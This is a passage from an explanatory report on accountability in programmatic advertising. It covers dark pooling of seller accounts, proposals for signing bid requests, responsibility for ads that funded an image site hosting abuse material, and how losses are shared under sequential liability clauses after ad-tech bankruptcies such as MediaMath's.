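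The 79,000 figure includes sites with a common owner and reseller accounts, which unrelated publishers share by design, so it is not a count of dark pools. Using a public list of domain owners, the researchers found mixed ownership in 85% of the pools that contained a misinformation site and 41% of those that did not. But the pools with a misinformation site were also about twenty times larger on average, and size alone could explain much of the difference, because a larger pool is more likely to have several owners.

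A site can also list an account that it never uses. To find pools in use, the researchers loaded each of the 669 misinformation sites twice in an automated browser and searched the advertising traffic for account numbers registered to someone else. They confirmed 297 pools across 38 exchanges. Of these, 203 had mixed ownership and 15 had a single owner. The researchers could not classify the other 79, which had not appeared in their data from the declarations. Because a browser mostly shows only the sellers that win an auction, 297 is a minimum for these sites.

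They then visited each site ten times and clicked on the ads to see who had placed them. Of the 2,068 advertisers they found, they counted 55 as "reputable" brands, including Nike, Microsoft and Harvard. Their rough test was whether the brand's website was among the world's 1,000 most popular. More than half of the misinformation sites in dark pools carried ads from these brands, compared with less than a third of those outside the pools. Pooling may not explain the difference, because misinformation sites with more visitors may find it easier both to join a pool and to attract big advertisers.

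The brands' replies are more direct evidence that some had not chosen these sites. Eleven of the 55 brands replied, and eight said they had not known about the ads or intended to place them. One brand suspected dark pooling and wrote that the misinformation site was absent from the logs its DSP had provided.

The SupplyChain object was not much help on these sites. Only 20.5% of the bid requests the researchers captured included one, and they could verify only 19% of those, or about 4% of all requests. But they captured the requests in a browser, so they could not see nodes that sellers further along the chain may have added on servers. The figures probably understate what DSPs receive.

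#### Later measurements

Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil is in the Details*, searched far more of the web, trying almost 7 million domains in February 2023 and finding ads.txt files on 456,971. They counted only accounts that sites listed as DIRECT, which unrelated sites should never share. Even under this stricter definition, they found 185,535 pools. They identified almost 15,000 of these as dark by comparing the organisations that registered the domains.

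The researchers call their dark-pool findings a lower limit because privacy services hide most registrations, so they could identify owners for only 3,981 websites. They also matched organisations by name, which causes some overcounting because two subsidiaries registered under different company names would look unrelated.

They also say that earlier work underestimated dark pooling by a factor of 15. The factor refers to the size of pools, not their number. On average, pools that contain fake news sites were 15 times as large in the full crawl as in the data from only the 100,000 most popular sites. Some increase was inevitable, because searching more sites can only add members to a given pool.

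The best example from Papadogiannakis and colleagues is account 100141 at Conversant, an ad platform. Conversant's sellers.json lists the account as belonging to 33Across, an intermediary, yet 42,412 websites listed it as DIRECT. So many publishers are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently, and the researchers suspect that resellers give clients the line to paste into their files. They found mismatched types for more than 26,000 accounts at 421 ad networks. They also identified 30 resellers that had registered as publishers on other platforms, where they could appeal to buyers who prefer to buy directly.

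More recent crawls have measured the declarations rather than the pools. In January 2024, *Before & After* (2024) collected ads.txt files from 1,132 misinformation sites and found entries for more than 1,100 ad networks. Because a site can list a network it has no relationship with, the study counted a relationship as real only if the network's sellers.json also listed the site.

Bădică and Bădică (2026), in *Optimizing Multi-Tier Intermediation in Programmatic Advertising*, found usable ads.txt files on 143,965 of 2.2 million domains. That is 6.5%, almost the same share as in the 2023 crawl, although the two crawls used different lists of sites and many sites have no ad space to sell. Among 5,315 publishers whose pages contained header bidding software, the files had about 5 million entries, or roughly 940 per publisher, which is more accounts than most publishers can know much about. Bădică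 and Bădică studied the routes that impressions take and did not count shared accounts, so the 2023 crawl has the most recent figures on pooling of these studies.

### What a signature proves

Ads.txt shows that a publisher has authorised a seller, but not that a particular request came from that publisher. Neal Richter, who co-chaired the group responsible for the OpenRTB message standard, drew this distinction between authorisation and authentication in AdExchanger's *Will Ads.cert Be The IAB's Next Big Inventory Clean-Up Play?*. IAB Tech Lab developed ads.cert to authenticate requests. In its first version, released as a beta in 2018, the publisher would add a digital signature to each request.

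To sign a message, the publisher's software computes a short checksum of it and encrypts the checksum with a private key that the publisher keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can decrypt the checksum and compare it with the message received. If they match, the holder of the private key signed this message and nobody has changed it since. The signature is no evidence that the message is true. If a publisher signs a request describing an ad at the top of a page, the signature is valid even if the ad is really at the bottom.

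This version covered only the publisher's own statement. In *Establishing Trust in Online Advertising With Signed Transactions*, Pastor, Cuevas and colleagues (2020) point out that a dishonest platform could copy a signed request and sell it to several buyers. They propose Ads.chain, in which every company along the route signs.

The publisher creates and signs the first block of the chain, which contains a unique transaction number, the IP address of the reader's device, details of the ad space, and the domain of the one company that now has the right to sell that space. That company checks the signature, then creates a second block with the first signature, its own details and the domain of the next company. An exchange cannot name the next company until its auction ends, so it gives bidders a temporary block and sends the winner the final one with the billing notice. If a company alters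 an earlier block, that block's signature no longer matches, and any later company can detect the change. The finished chain would be a record of the companies that handled the impression, signed by each of them. The auditors in Britain did not have such a record.

Signing takes time, and bidders may have only about 120 milliseconds to respond. Pastor and colleagues built a small ad market in a laboratory and measured the delay that Ads.chain added. With the faster of two common signature methods, they report about 0.2 milliseconds per ad space at the publisher and 2.6 milliseconds at an SSP. These figures are 99th-percentile delays, averaged across server sizes and loads. In the worst configurations they rose to 0.6 and 4.4 milliseconds, and the slower method added up to 14.4 milliseconds at the SSP. The faster method's worst delay is less than 4% of a 120-millisecond deadline, so speed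 does not seem to be a good reason to reject signatures, though the test used only one SSP and one exchange and was much simpler than the real market.

### How far companies have adopted signatures

IAB Tech Lab had hoped companies would adopt Ads.cert in early 2019, but it was still "sidelined" in the third quarter of 2020, according to AdExchanger (2020). The 2021 version was narrower at first. IAB Canada's *IAB Tech Lab Launches New Security Protocols* (2021) explains that the initial release dealt with fraud in server-side ad insertion, where a server places ads into streaming video before the video reaches the viewer. That release authenticated billing notices and left bid requests and the SupplyChain object to future releases.

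Unlike a signature made with one company's private key, the new protocol gives an outsider only weak evidence for settling a dispute between two connected companies. HUMAN, a company that sells fraud detection, explains that each company combines its own private key with the other's public key, and both arrive at the same shared secret. They can use the secret to confirm each other's identity, but since both know it, either could have produced any given message. IAB Tech Lab's *ads.cert Authenticated Connections* (2021) presents the protocol as one layer among several and says that the user, device, publisher, intermediaries and buyer all need to be authenticated.

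HUMAN supports Ads.cert but describes its adoption as slow, in an undated post that gives no figures. Ads.chain was not yet on the market when its inventors published it, and they were looking for companies to try it. They hoped buyers would encourage sellers to sign by paying less for impressions with gaps in the chain, or by refusing them. This would require many buyers to act, and the first exchange to require complete chains would have less to sell.

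### Which failures signatures would cure

Sometimes a declaration is missing. For about half of the 79,000 pools in the 2022 study, the researchers could not identify the account's owner, most often because the platform's sellers.json did not list the account or because a company in the chain had published no sellers.json. Other entries were confidential, which the standard allows. Signatures cannot fill these gaps, but buyers can refuse to bid when information is missing, and some apparently do. Equativ warns sellers that ignoring the standards can cost them revenue, and Vekaria and colleagues found that misinformation sites with an ads.txt file attracted twice as many brands on average as those without one.

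The standards can also leave out a company, since one that handled a request without being paid for the impression has not had to appear in the SupplyChain object. In 2026, IAB Tech Lab proposed adding these companies with "hp" set to 0 and took comments until 21 August, according to TV Technology's *IAB Tech Lab Releases SupplyChain v1.1* (2026). Chains will look longer as a result, but Rob Hazan of The Trade Desk argued that buyers are better off with a long chain that discloses everyone than a short one that hides important information.

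Signatures help most against false declarations, but only when the lie is told in someone else's name. If an intermediary puts okay.example in a request for space on bad.example, Ads.chain would require a first block signed by okay.example, and the intermediary could not produce one without okay.example's private key. A small publisher that let the intermediary sign for it would lose this protection. When a company lies in its own name, its signature is still valid. A reseller can sign a statement that it is a publisher, and fakesportsnews.example can sign a request that uses account 7731 as DIRECT. The buyer would still be deceived, though it would later have proof of who made the false statement.

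Pastor and colleagues would rely on the certificates that websites already use for secure connections. A certification authority can issue one after checking only that the applicant controls the domain, so a valid signature from fakesportsnews.example would not show who operates the site or whether anyone has vetted it. Sellers can also misrepresent the device and app on which an ad will appear, because they supply that information themselves. IAB Tech Lab's *Ads.cert* (2022) proposes authenticated devices, for which the manufacturer would vouch instead. Unlike a seller's signature alone, this would add a second party with its own knowledge of the device and less reason to lie.

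The last kind of failure can occur even when every statement is true. An intermediary can sell space from 500 websites through one account, correctly registered as INTERMEDIARY, and all 500 can correctly list it as RESELLER. Its SupplyChain object can accurately start with the intermediary if the completeness flag is set to 0. Even if everyone signed these statements, the buyer would have an authentic, truthful record that doesn't trace back to the website. Ads.chain would help only because its first block must come from the publisher, and only if buyers rejected chains that began anywhere else. Requiring every site to have its own account number would also reveal most of what is missing, without any signatures.

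Such a rule would remove some of the convenience that makes pooling attractive. Google has a programme that lets approved partners manage ad space for many publishers. Vekaria and colleagues linked 15 of their confirmed dark pools to this programme, and Google's partners in those pools served 27 misinformation sites. The researchers could not tell from public documents whether Google or the partner was supposed to vet each site. They suspect that exchanges have given partners the power to admit websites to the market but have not properly handed over the duty to check them.

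## Who must act when many companies each play a small part

When an exchange and its partner could each have checked a website and neither did, each can say that it was the other's job. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this kind of difficulty the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to what a government does, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. Thompson proposed judging each official by their own contribution, with allowance for ignorance and compulsion. He opposed blaming whoever was at the top, who may have had little control, or the organisation as a whole, which would excuse everyone in it.

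The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s after failures by various people and organisations. We normally blame people for a harm if they caused it and were at fault. When many people contribute, those closest to the harm may not have made the decisions that led to it, and nobody can seem to meet both conditions.

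In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh looked at software that companies assemble from services run by other companies. The many hands in these supply chains belong to separate firms, connected by contracts and flows of data. Each firm can usually see only a few steps along the chain, a limit the paper calls the accountability horizon. An advertiser that cannot learn the terms between its DSP and an SSP faces the same limit.

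Someone could use these facts to argue that nobody is to blame when such a chain does harm:

1. Each company did only the part its contracts gave it.
2. No company saw the whole chain.
3. A company is to blame for a harm only if it knew about the harm and could have stopped it.
4. So no company is to blame.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true. A company can know enough to act without seeing the whole chain, and a contract that requires it to do one task rarely forbids it from doing more. The premises are also doubtful, at least in the ad industry's best-documented recent case.

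### Ads on an image-hosting site

In late 2024 the research firm Adalytics was studying US government ads shown to bots. It was searching the archive of URLScan.io, whose bot visits web pages and saves screenshots, including any ads. A page archived that November from an image-hosting site appeared to contain child sexual abuse material, and ads had loaded on it. Adalytics closed the page and alerted the FBI and child-protection bodies. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection examined some of the images Adalytics reported and believed they met Canada's legal definition of such material.

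Adalytics published the findings on 7 February 2025 in *Are ad tech vendors facilitating or monitoring ads on a website*. Anyone could upload a picture to the site without an account, hide it from search engines and set it to delete itself. The site did not disclose its owner. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) handles reports of such material in the United States. It had notified the site of two items in 2021, five in 2022 and 20 in 2023, and had published these counts each year.

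Dozens of well-known advertisers had ads on the site, including Starbucks, Unilever, the charity Save the Children and the US Department of Homeland Security. Adalytics left out any page that might be illegal, so its published examples show ads beside legal pornography. It did not estimate how many ads had run beside abuse material or how much money the site had earned.

On the same day, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to six organisations. Two were Amazon and Google, which had placed ads on the site. Two were verification companies, DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science (IAS), which advertisers pay to check where their ads appear. The other two were TAG, the certification body behind TAG TrustNet, and the Media Rating Council (MRC), which accredits companies that measure advertising.

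| | What they did | What they knew or could have found out | What they could have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisers | Paid for the ads | That ads ran on the site, but often not on which pages | Their own ads on the site |
| Amazon and Google | Placed ads on the site | The site's hidden ownership and NCMEC's published counts | Every ad they placed there |
| DoubleVerify and IAS | Measured ads and rated pages | The addresses of pages where their code ran | Ads of clients that had chosen blocking |
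| TAG and the MRC | Certified or accredited some of these companies | NCMEC's counts and any complaints | No ads directly, but they could suspend a company's status |

The people who uploaded the images and whoever ran the site bear the most direct responsibility. The many-hands argument concerns the companies that helped pay for the site.

### Companies that kept to their part

Amazon's vice-president of public policy told the senators that the ads were a "clear breach" of the company's own policies, according to Adgully's *Ads on CSAM site*. Google's publisher policies also prohibit ads on such material, as the senators pointed out in their letter to Google (U.S. Senate, 2025).

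DoubleVerify's defence is closer to the first premise. Its *Statement on Adalytics Report* (2025) says that its code may be on a page only to measure an ad, and that each client's settings determine where its ads can run. DoubleVerify had classified some of the site's pages as "Adult & Sexual", and in the previous 30 days it had blocked tens of thousands of ads from the site for clients that used blocking. Adalytics accepts that the code may only have been measuring ads, and that verification companies may have warned clients who then decided to keep advertising on the site.

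That would not explain the reports some clients received. Several advertisers told Adalytics that their verification companies had rated all their measured ads on the site as safe or suitable, and media buyers said the same in Digiday's *Amazon, Google and verification vendors among ad tech cohort under fire*. URLScan.io's archive contained some of the same advertisers' ads on explicit pages, which makes it less likely that those buyers' ads ran only on harmless ones. DoubleVerify classifies a page only after it has carried enough ads, so some explicit pages would have had no classification.

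The premise holds best for the companies that TAG had certified. According to the U.S. Senate (2025) letter to TAG, at least nine of them had taken part in placing ads on the site. TAG's brand safety rules list kinds of content that must not carry ads, but the senators noted that the rules do not mention websites engaged in illegal activity. An ad beside a holiday photo on the same site would comply, although its revenue would help pay for hosting the site's other content. TAG investigated, and TechIntelPro's *TAG 2025 Impact Report* states that TAG's investigations found no violations of its guidelines in 2025.

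If TAG was right, the certified companies followed its rules and still helped to fund the site. Following the rules is a poor excuse for companies that have influence over them. Sutton (2025) notes in *Brand safety fail* that TAG's members, which include Google and Amazon, fund it. Arielle Garcia of Check My Ads, a watchdog group, told him that industry standards tend to suit the largest companies in the groups that write them.

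### Knowing the site but not the page

The second premise is probably true, since no company could see every ad, page, payment and notice. The gap between domain-level and page-level reporting drew the most complaints. A domain-level report shows, for example, that 4,000 of an advertiser's ads ran on photos.example. A page-level report gives the full address, or URL, of each page, such as photos.example/a81x. An advertiser can guess roughly what the pages it hasn't seen are like on a news site, but not on a site where strangers can upload anything. If the uploaders have hidden their pages, the advertiser can't find them by searching either.

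One large international brand could see in its buying platform that it had advertised on the site, but not which pages had carried its ads. Amazon's reports listed only the domain, and AdExchanger's *Lawmakers Demand Answers From Ad Tech Vendors Allegedly Monetizing CSAM* reports that buyers described getting information on Google's automated Performance Max campaigns as a major hassle. Verification companies were better placed to identify the pages because their code loads with the ad. The U.S. Senate (2025) letter to DoubleVerify argues that the company should therefore have been able to see the full address, yet generally withheld detailed page-level data from its clients over the long term.

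In Digiday's *Amazon Ads to change URL transparency and reporting after high-profile CSAM report*, DoubleVerify replied that clients had always been able to get URLs on demand. IAS said it had offered full URLs since 2021, and by default for content it had labelled unsafe or unsuitable. But if IAS had rated all of an advertiser's ads safe, the advertiser would receive an empty list by default. Page-level data is most useful for catching a verification company's mistakes, and this list would omit unsafe pages that IAS had wrongly rated safe.

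An ad platform that distrusted the site could have kept its ads off it by blocking the whole domain, without identifying a single illegal page. Google seems to have done so before the report came out, since Adalytics saw no sign of Google's systems placing ads there in January 2025. Adalytics also found no ads placed by The Trade Desk or several other companies in more than three years of archived pages. It cautions that this could be a chance result of which pages were sampled, but one agency buyer checked The Trade Desk's logs for his or her own campaigns and found no ads on the site.

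Google's apparent withdrawal did not end the site's advertising, because other companies were still supplying ads. Any of them could have argued that leaving would make no difference. Thompson discussed this excuse ("if I hadn't done it, someone else would have") and did not think it removed responsibility. Each platform controlled its own payments to the site, and if every platform could excuse itself by pointing to the others, none would have a reason to stop.

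### Ignorance as an excuse

The third premise is plausible if "knew" includes "should have known". Thompson argued that officials can be responsible for a wrong they did not foresee if they should have realised that wrongs of that kind were likely. Probably nobody at Amazon knew what was on the page that Adalytics found. But a site with anonymous uploads, hidden pages, automatic deletion and no named owner was an obvious risk, even to someone who had not seen NCMEC's notices.

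How much a company should have known depends partly on how hard it was to find out. DoubleVerify argues that it cannot feasibly assess every page on the internet that carries very few ads. It also says that its clients' ads on the site made up 0.000047% of all the ads it measured over 30 days. The difficulty of checking every page is a fair point, but someone hiding illegal images would also use pages that few people visit and that soon disappear, so a threshold based on traffic is likely to miss them. Garcia answers that the companies only needed to vet the websites they were helping to fund. This site was already on NCMEC's list, and she says that Google had flagged it for pirated content elsewhere in its own systems.

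NCMEC's notices were a good reason for Amazon or Google to look more closely at this site, and a brief look would have found pornography and an anonymous owner. The notices alone would not have been enough to justify cutting the site off. Twenty-seven in three years is a small number for a site with tens of millions of visits a month, and Adalytics warns that a count can make a conscientious platform look bad. A rule that cut off every site on NCMEC's list could punish hosts that deal promptly with reports.

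The MRC had told verification companies to do something similar. Its guidelines, quoted in the U.S. Senate (2025) letter to the MRC, call for checking sources against lists of "known illegal entities", followed by continuing evaluation. They also call for a process for telling the authorities and the industry when a company finds an illegal source missing from those lists. The senators asked whether DoubleVerify and IAS had ever reported this site. In its public statement, DoubleVerify described past help to law enforcement but did not answer that question.

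A company can also choose not to know, or to keep others from knowing. One brand executive told Adalytics that platforms withheld page addresses to protect their reputation and business, not because of any technical limit. Outsiders can't easily verify that motive, but AdExchanger's reporting makes the incentive clear. An agency buyer checked the logs and found that the smaller ad companies had placed "literally a few" ads on the site. The buyer expected those companies to suffer most because their logs made the ads visible. The buyer believed Amazon and Google had "almost certainly served more", but those two companies did not share the logs that would show it.

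If companies can avoid blame by not knowing, they have a reason to keep poor records and share little. Holding them responsible for what an easy check would have found removes that reason. The same applies to advertisers, some of which avoided looking closely at their own ad buying because they feared liability. But advertisers have a better excuse in this case, because many asked for page addresses and their suppliers refused to provide them.

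Some companies were more to blame than others. Amazon and Google directly controlled the ads and had warning signs they could have checked. The verification companies had better information about individual pages but could block ads only for some clients. TAG and the MRC were less directly involved with the ads, and are more to blame for weak rules or weak enforcement than for any particular placement.

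### Refunds and new reports

Amazon blocked the site and told Digiday that it had refunded all the affected advertisers, but would not say how many there were or how much it had paid. Google told AdExchanger that it had terminated both accounts involved. Google had reportedly issued refunds too by the time Digiday published *Advertisers are calling for full URL-level campaign reporting* about a month later. The refunds compensated advertisers for a bad purchase but did not address the harm to the children in the pictures.

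Amazon also announced page-level reporting for its DSP. DoubleVerify planned to extend its own page-level reporting in three stages, according to Campaign Asia's *DoubleVerify to add URL-level reporting amid CASM controversy*. Clients could request detailed reports immediately. They would later be able to view them in the company's analytics software, and eventually send the data to other systems. DoubleVerify also said it would create a category that lets clients avoid all file-sharing sites. The Trade Desk told Digiday that it was not planning to build page-level reporting, though clients with the necessary skill can in theory extract page addresses from its raw data.

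Page addresses may help advertisers less than they expect. Rocky Moss, who runs DeepSee.io, a company that assesses publishers, told Digiday that an advertiser would need a large number of web crawlers and many hours of work to make good use of the addresses. Many of the pages may have been deleted automatically by the time a report arrives. An advertiser also cannot safely send staff to look for abuse material because, as Adalytics notes, intentionally viewing it is a crime under US law. The addresses are more useful once the authorities have identified an illegal page, because an advertiser with good records can then find out whether it paid for ads there and ask for its money back.

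Page-level reporting could also shift the job of checking sites to the wrong companies. A platform that sends an advertiser a million page addresses can later claim that the advertiser had all the information it needed. Hundreds of advertisers would then each have to inspect the same site, when the platform could inspect it once.

Check My Ads filed a complaint asking TAG to suspend non-compliant companies for six months while an independent auditor examined them in public. TAG reports that after its investigation it arranged for an NCMEC executive to brief members on how to identify such material and refer it to law enforcement. Garcia wants the law to go further, with "know your customer" rules like those for banks that would require an ad platform to establish who owns a website before paying it.

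### An experiment in telling companies

Vetting by the platforms seems sensible, but there was little evidence about which companies in an ad chain would act on a warning. Vekaria and colleagues published an experiment on this in 2026, using dark pools, in which unrelated websites share one seller account, rather than the image-hosting site. Over nine months, they warned companies whose accounts or ads had appeared in pools that included misinformation, phishing, piracy and other problem websites.

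The researchers identified about 2,900 recipients: 1,700 popular publishers, 644 ad networks (their term for exchanges, SSPs and similar intermediaries) and 635 advertisers. They randomly divided each group into thirds. One third received emails from academics, another received emails under the name of Check My Ads, and the last served as controls and heard nothing until the end. The researchers sent about 1,900 warnings during the experiment, but about a fifth never arrived, and about 1,500 companies opened theirs. Each email came with a report that listed up to 25 examples and suggested remedies.

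Vekaria and colleagues emailed publishers first, then ad networks, then advertisers. They guessed that this order ran from least to most influential, and chose it so that enough pools would be left for the later rounds. They used separate rounds so they could tell whether a network had acted on their email or on a publisher's complaint. They looked for pools one to two weeks before each round and again four to five weeks after it.

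To measure the effect of writing to companies, the researchers paired each company with a control that had started with a similar number of pools or problem sites, then subtracted the control's change from the company's. If a network went from 10 pools to 8 while its control stayed at 10, the result was −2. The researchers counted any negative result as remedial action.

| Intended recipients | What the researchers counted | Pairs with a negative result | Average over all pairs |
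|---|---|---|---|
| Publishers | Problem sites using the publisher's account numbers | 54.0% | +2.9 |
| Ad networks | Pools using account numbers the network had issued | 81.6% | −0.7 |
| Ad networks | Pools using account numbers it held at other networks | 76.9% | +3.2 |
| Advertisers | Pools at the ad networks that had placed their ads | 72.6% | +0.7 |

The 81.6% is the share of notified ad networks that did better than their paired controls, not the share that fixed their pools. It includes networks that removed only some of their pools, and it can include a network that got worse. A network that went from 10 pools to 11 while its control went from 10 to 13 would also score −2. If the emails had done nothing, about half the pairs would have scored negative by chance, or fewer if many had tied, so the publishers' 54% is weak evidence of any effect. The ad networks' figure is well above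 half, but there were twice as many notified networks as controls, so some controls must have been used more than once. A few controls that happened to get worse could have made many networks look better.

The averages are less encouraging. Notified networks ended up with 0.7 fewer pools each than their controls, a small improvement. For publishers, the number of problem sites rose by 2.9 more than among the controls. In the pairs where the publisher improved, the average improvement was 30 sites, because a publisher that leaves a large pool escapes many bad sites at once. For the overall average to be +2.9, the remaining pairs must have worsened by about 42 sites on average. Because the results vary so much, the experiment cannot establish much about whether notifying publishers helps or hurts.

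The publishers' emails explain more convincingly why they found it hard to act. One small publisher deleted the suspicious lines from its ads.txt file, then wrote, "I'm not sure how to contact all the various other players". Another had always pasted in whatever lines an ad company gave it. A publisher can edit its own file, but it can't remove its account number from someone else's. The ad network that issues the numbers can reassign or cancel them. One network replied that every site in its report was legitimate, and within hours added a note to its public list of sellers that it no longer worked with the misinformation publisher.

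This gives some support to placing the duty on the company with the most control, but less than the gap between 81.6% and 54% suggests, because the researchers measured different things for different groups. A network's score depended on accounts it ran, while a publisher's score depended largely on what strangers did with its number. The advertisers' score really measured ad networks' behaviour. Some networks may also have heard from publishers in the first round, in which case the publishers deserve part of the credit.

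The experiment also can't show what would happen under a legal duty, because the researchers sent polite emails that networks could ignore without penalty. A duty might make networks act more thoroughly, or it might lead them to drop small publishers that are expensive to vet. The researchers checked again after about a month, which was too soon to tell whether the bad sites had joined other pools. A high response rate doesn't prove that networks were at fault for the pools, because the company best able to fix a problem may not have caused it.

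A network that has been sent a dated list of its own suspicious accounts will find it harder to claim that it didn't know about them. Vekaria and colleagues suggest that IAB Tech Lab, which already collects ads.txt and sellers.json files every day, could send such lists automatically. Keeping the networks' contact details up to date would be manageable because there are far fewer ad networks than publishers or advertisers. But an advertiser that wants its money back needs a company that has obligations to it, and the networks in the experiment had none to the researchers.

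## Who is legally liable in the ad supply chain

Contracts decide most of what companies in the ad chain owe each other. Many contain a sequential liability clause, which excuses a company from paying its supplier if its own customer has not paid. This reverses the rule in most trades, where a wholesaler whose customer goes bankrupt still has to pay its suppliers. According to Digiday, agencies introduced the clause to protect themselves from advertisers that failed to pay, and it later spread to DSPs and SSPs. European data protection law, by contrast, can make several companies liable for the same use of someone's data, whatever their contracts say.

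### Where the loss lands

Suppose an advertiser buys £100 of ads through a DSP. The DSP keeps £10 and owes the SSP £90, and the SSP keeps £10 and owes the publisher £80. The ads run in March. The SSP pays the publisher in April, before the DSP has paid it. In May the advertiser pays the DSP £100, and the DSP goes bankrupt before paying the SSP anything.

With a sequential liability clause, the SSP can take back the £80, for example by deducting it from later payments. The publisher then goes unpaid for the ads it showed, the SSP loses its £10 fee, and the advertiser has what it paid for. If the SSP had guaranteed payment instead, it would lose £90, its £10 fee plus the £80 it had already paid the publisher.

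The result depends on which company fails. The table assumes that nobody recovers anything from the bankruptcy and that every contract in the chain has the same rule.

| Company that fails | Losses with sequential liability | Losses if each company guarantees payment |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser, before paying | DSP £10, SSP £10, publisher £80 | DSP £100 |
| DSP, after the advertiser pays | SSP £10, publisher £80 | SSP £90 |
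| SSP, after the DSP pays | Publisher £80 | Publisher £80 |

Under guarantees, the company that dealt directly with the failed company bears the whole loss, while sequential liability passes most of it to the publisher at the end of the chain. A sequential liability clause makes no difference when the SSP fails, because the publisher dealt with the SSP directly.

Someone in the chain is nearly always extending credit. AdExchanger's *Sizmek’s Bankruptcy Is Changing How The Supply Side Manages DSP Debts* explains that brands and agencies often took 90 or even 120 days to pay DSPs, which had to pay SSPs within 30 to 60 days. Brands had started taking longer to pay during the recession of the late 2000s. DSPs accepted this because they had venture capital to spend and little bargaining power. SSPs offered publishers quick payment to win their business.

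### Two bankruptcies

Sizmek, a DSP, went bankrupt in 2019 owing PubMatic, a large SSP, $5.9 million. It owed smaller sums to other companies. The video exchange SpotX was owed almost $400,000, had already passed some of that money to publishers, and asked them to return it. PulsePoint was owed $295,000 and chose to absorb most of the loss, since reclaiming money for legitimate campaigns could damage its relationships with publishers. The French company Smart had refused to give any DSP more than 30 days' credit and had little to reclaim.

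MediaMath, one of the oldest DSPs, filed for bankruptcy on 30 June 2023. It reported owing $100 million to $500 million to between 200 and 999 creditors, according to AdExchanger's *MediaMath Owes More Than $100 Million To At Least 200 Companies*. Its assets were supposedly in the same range. Goldman Sachs had a secured claim, so it would be repaid before the SSPs, whose claims were unsecured. In August another ad company, Infillion, bought MediaMath for $22 million without taking on its debts. Digiday's *MediaMath has signed dozens of SSPs* (2024) puts those debts at more than $125 million, so the sale price alone would have covered less than a fifth of them.

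AdExchanger's *Publishers Cry Foul As SSPs Claw Back Revenue Lost To MediaMath’s Bankruptcy* reported how several SSPs planned to treat their publishers.

| SSP | What MediaMath owed it | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Magnite | $12.6 million | Withheld or adjusted payments to publishers |
| PubMatic | $10.5 million | Reclaimed money from publishers |
| Index Exchange | $2.2 million | Paid publishers in full |
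| Google | $1.7 million | Kept paying publishers |
| GumGum | $1.4 million | Declined to reclaim money |

Publishers said Wunderkind was also reclaiming money, while Colossus said it would pay everyone. Neither company is on AdExchanger's list of advertising companies that MediaMath owed more than $1 million.

The companies in the table that spared their publishers also had the least to lose. This could mean that sparing publishers cost them little, or that they had been more careful about lending. Index Exchange and GumGum both say in AdExchanger's *Here's Some Differentiation* that they had limited MediaMath's credit. GumGum had noticed MediaMath coming close to breaking its payment terms and repeatedly asking for more time. PubMatic's finance chief, Steve Pantelick, denied that his company had misjudged the risk. He said PubMatic was owed more because MediaMath bought more through it than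 through other SSPs, and that MediaMath had paid on time until it filed for bankruptcy, except around the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank.

Both accounts could be true, since MediaMath may not have treated all its suppliers the same way. GumGum also had a sequential liability clause available, so an SSP could have one and still check its buyers.

### Should intermediaries carry the risk?

Pantelick's defence of the clause is that an SSP provides technology, and its fees are too small to pay for other companies' bad debts. "The economics don't justify taking on the risk," he told AdExchanger. In the example above, the SSP that guarantees payment stands to earn £10 and could lose £80 of its own cash. If *p* is the chance that the DSP fails before paying, the SSP's expected gain is:

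10(1 − *p*) − 80*p* = 10 − 90*p*

This is positive as long as *p* is below one in nine. Few DSPs are that risky, so the average cost of a guarantee looks affordable. PubMatic says it had no bad debt in the three years before MediaMath failed.

The stronger argument for the clause is that the losses come all at once. When a DSP fails, it leaves several weeks or months of impressions unpaid. In early 2026 buyers owed Magnite almost nine times its revenue for the quarter. If Magnite had guaranteed every payment and buyers owing a tenth of that debt had defaulted, it could have lost most of a quarter's revenue.

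Insurance offers only partial protection. GumGum's Adam Schenkel told AdExchanger that policies were expensive and often excluded the riskiest partners or capped their coverage, while fully covering companies such as Google that were never likely to fail. Some SSPs have sold publishers protection for an extra share of revenue, which publishing consultant Charlie Castell described as asking publishers to pay a bit more for SSPs to do their jobs.

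The argument against the clause uses the same calculation. An SSP that can reclaim the £80 has an expected gain of 10(1 − *p*), which is positive however likely the DSP is to fail. Apart from its running costs and the risk of angering publishers, it has no financial reason to turn any buyer away. The publisher has a strong reason to turn away risky buyers but knows much less about them, because it has no contract with the DSP and does not see the kind of late payments or requests for longer terms that worried GumGum.

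Pantelick answered that PubMatic gives publishers tools to choose buyers and assess their finances, so the credit decision is the publishers' own. These tools help, but each publisher would have to judge every DSP from a distance. As with vetting websites, it seems more sensible for the SSP to do the work once. Forrester's *MediaMath Bankruptcy Fallout* also objects that the industry normally reclaims money for fraudulent traffic, whereas these publishers had shown valid ads to real people.

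The best arrangement is probably a limited guarantee, under which the SSP pays publishers up to the credit limit it has set for a DSP. Above that limit, the DSP could pay in advance, or a publisher could knowingly accept the risk. After earlier failures, SpotX adopted part of this idea by making publishers do their own billing if they wanted to sell to a DSP it considered risky.

### Contracts since MediaMath

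Credit checks have changed more than the clause has. After Sizmek's failure, PubMatic's chief executive talked about making DSPs pay in advance once they passed a spending limit. PubMatic later required MediaMath to pay every two weeks, but MediaMath still owed PubMatic nearly twice as much in 2023 as Sizmek had in 2019.

The music app Audiomack has been removing sequential liability from its contracts where it can. When an SSP insists on the clause, Audiomack warns that it will end the relationship if the SSP uses it. But Digiday's *WTF is sequential liability* says that publishers generally lack the bargaining power to get rid of the clause, and AdExchanger's *Will Claw-Backed Pubs Hold A Grudge?* (2023) found that publishers expected little to change, because buyers would not give up the clause's advantages.

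When Infillion relaunched MediaMath, many of the old creditors, including Magnite and PubMatic, returned and signed new contracts. Several of Infillion's partners told Digiday that they were checking credit more rigorously. The Trade Desk and Magnite still reported terms of this kind in 2026.

### Joint controllers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places most of its duties on the "controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Those that decide this together are joint controllers. Article 26 requires them to agree who will carry out which duties, but *Explaining joint controller* (Rijo, 2026) points out that this agreement does not divide their liability.

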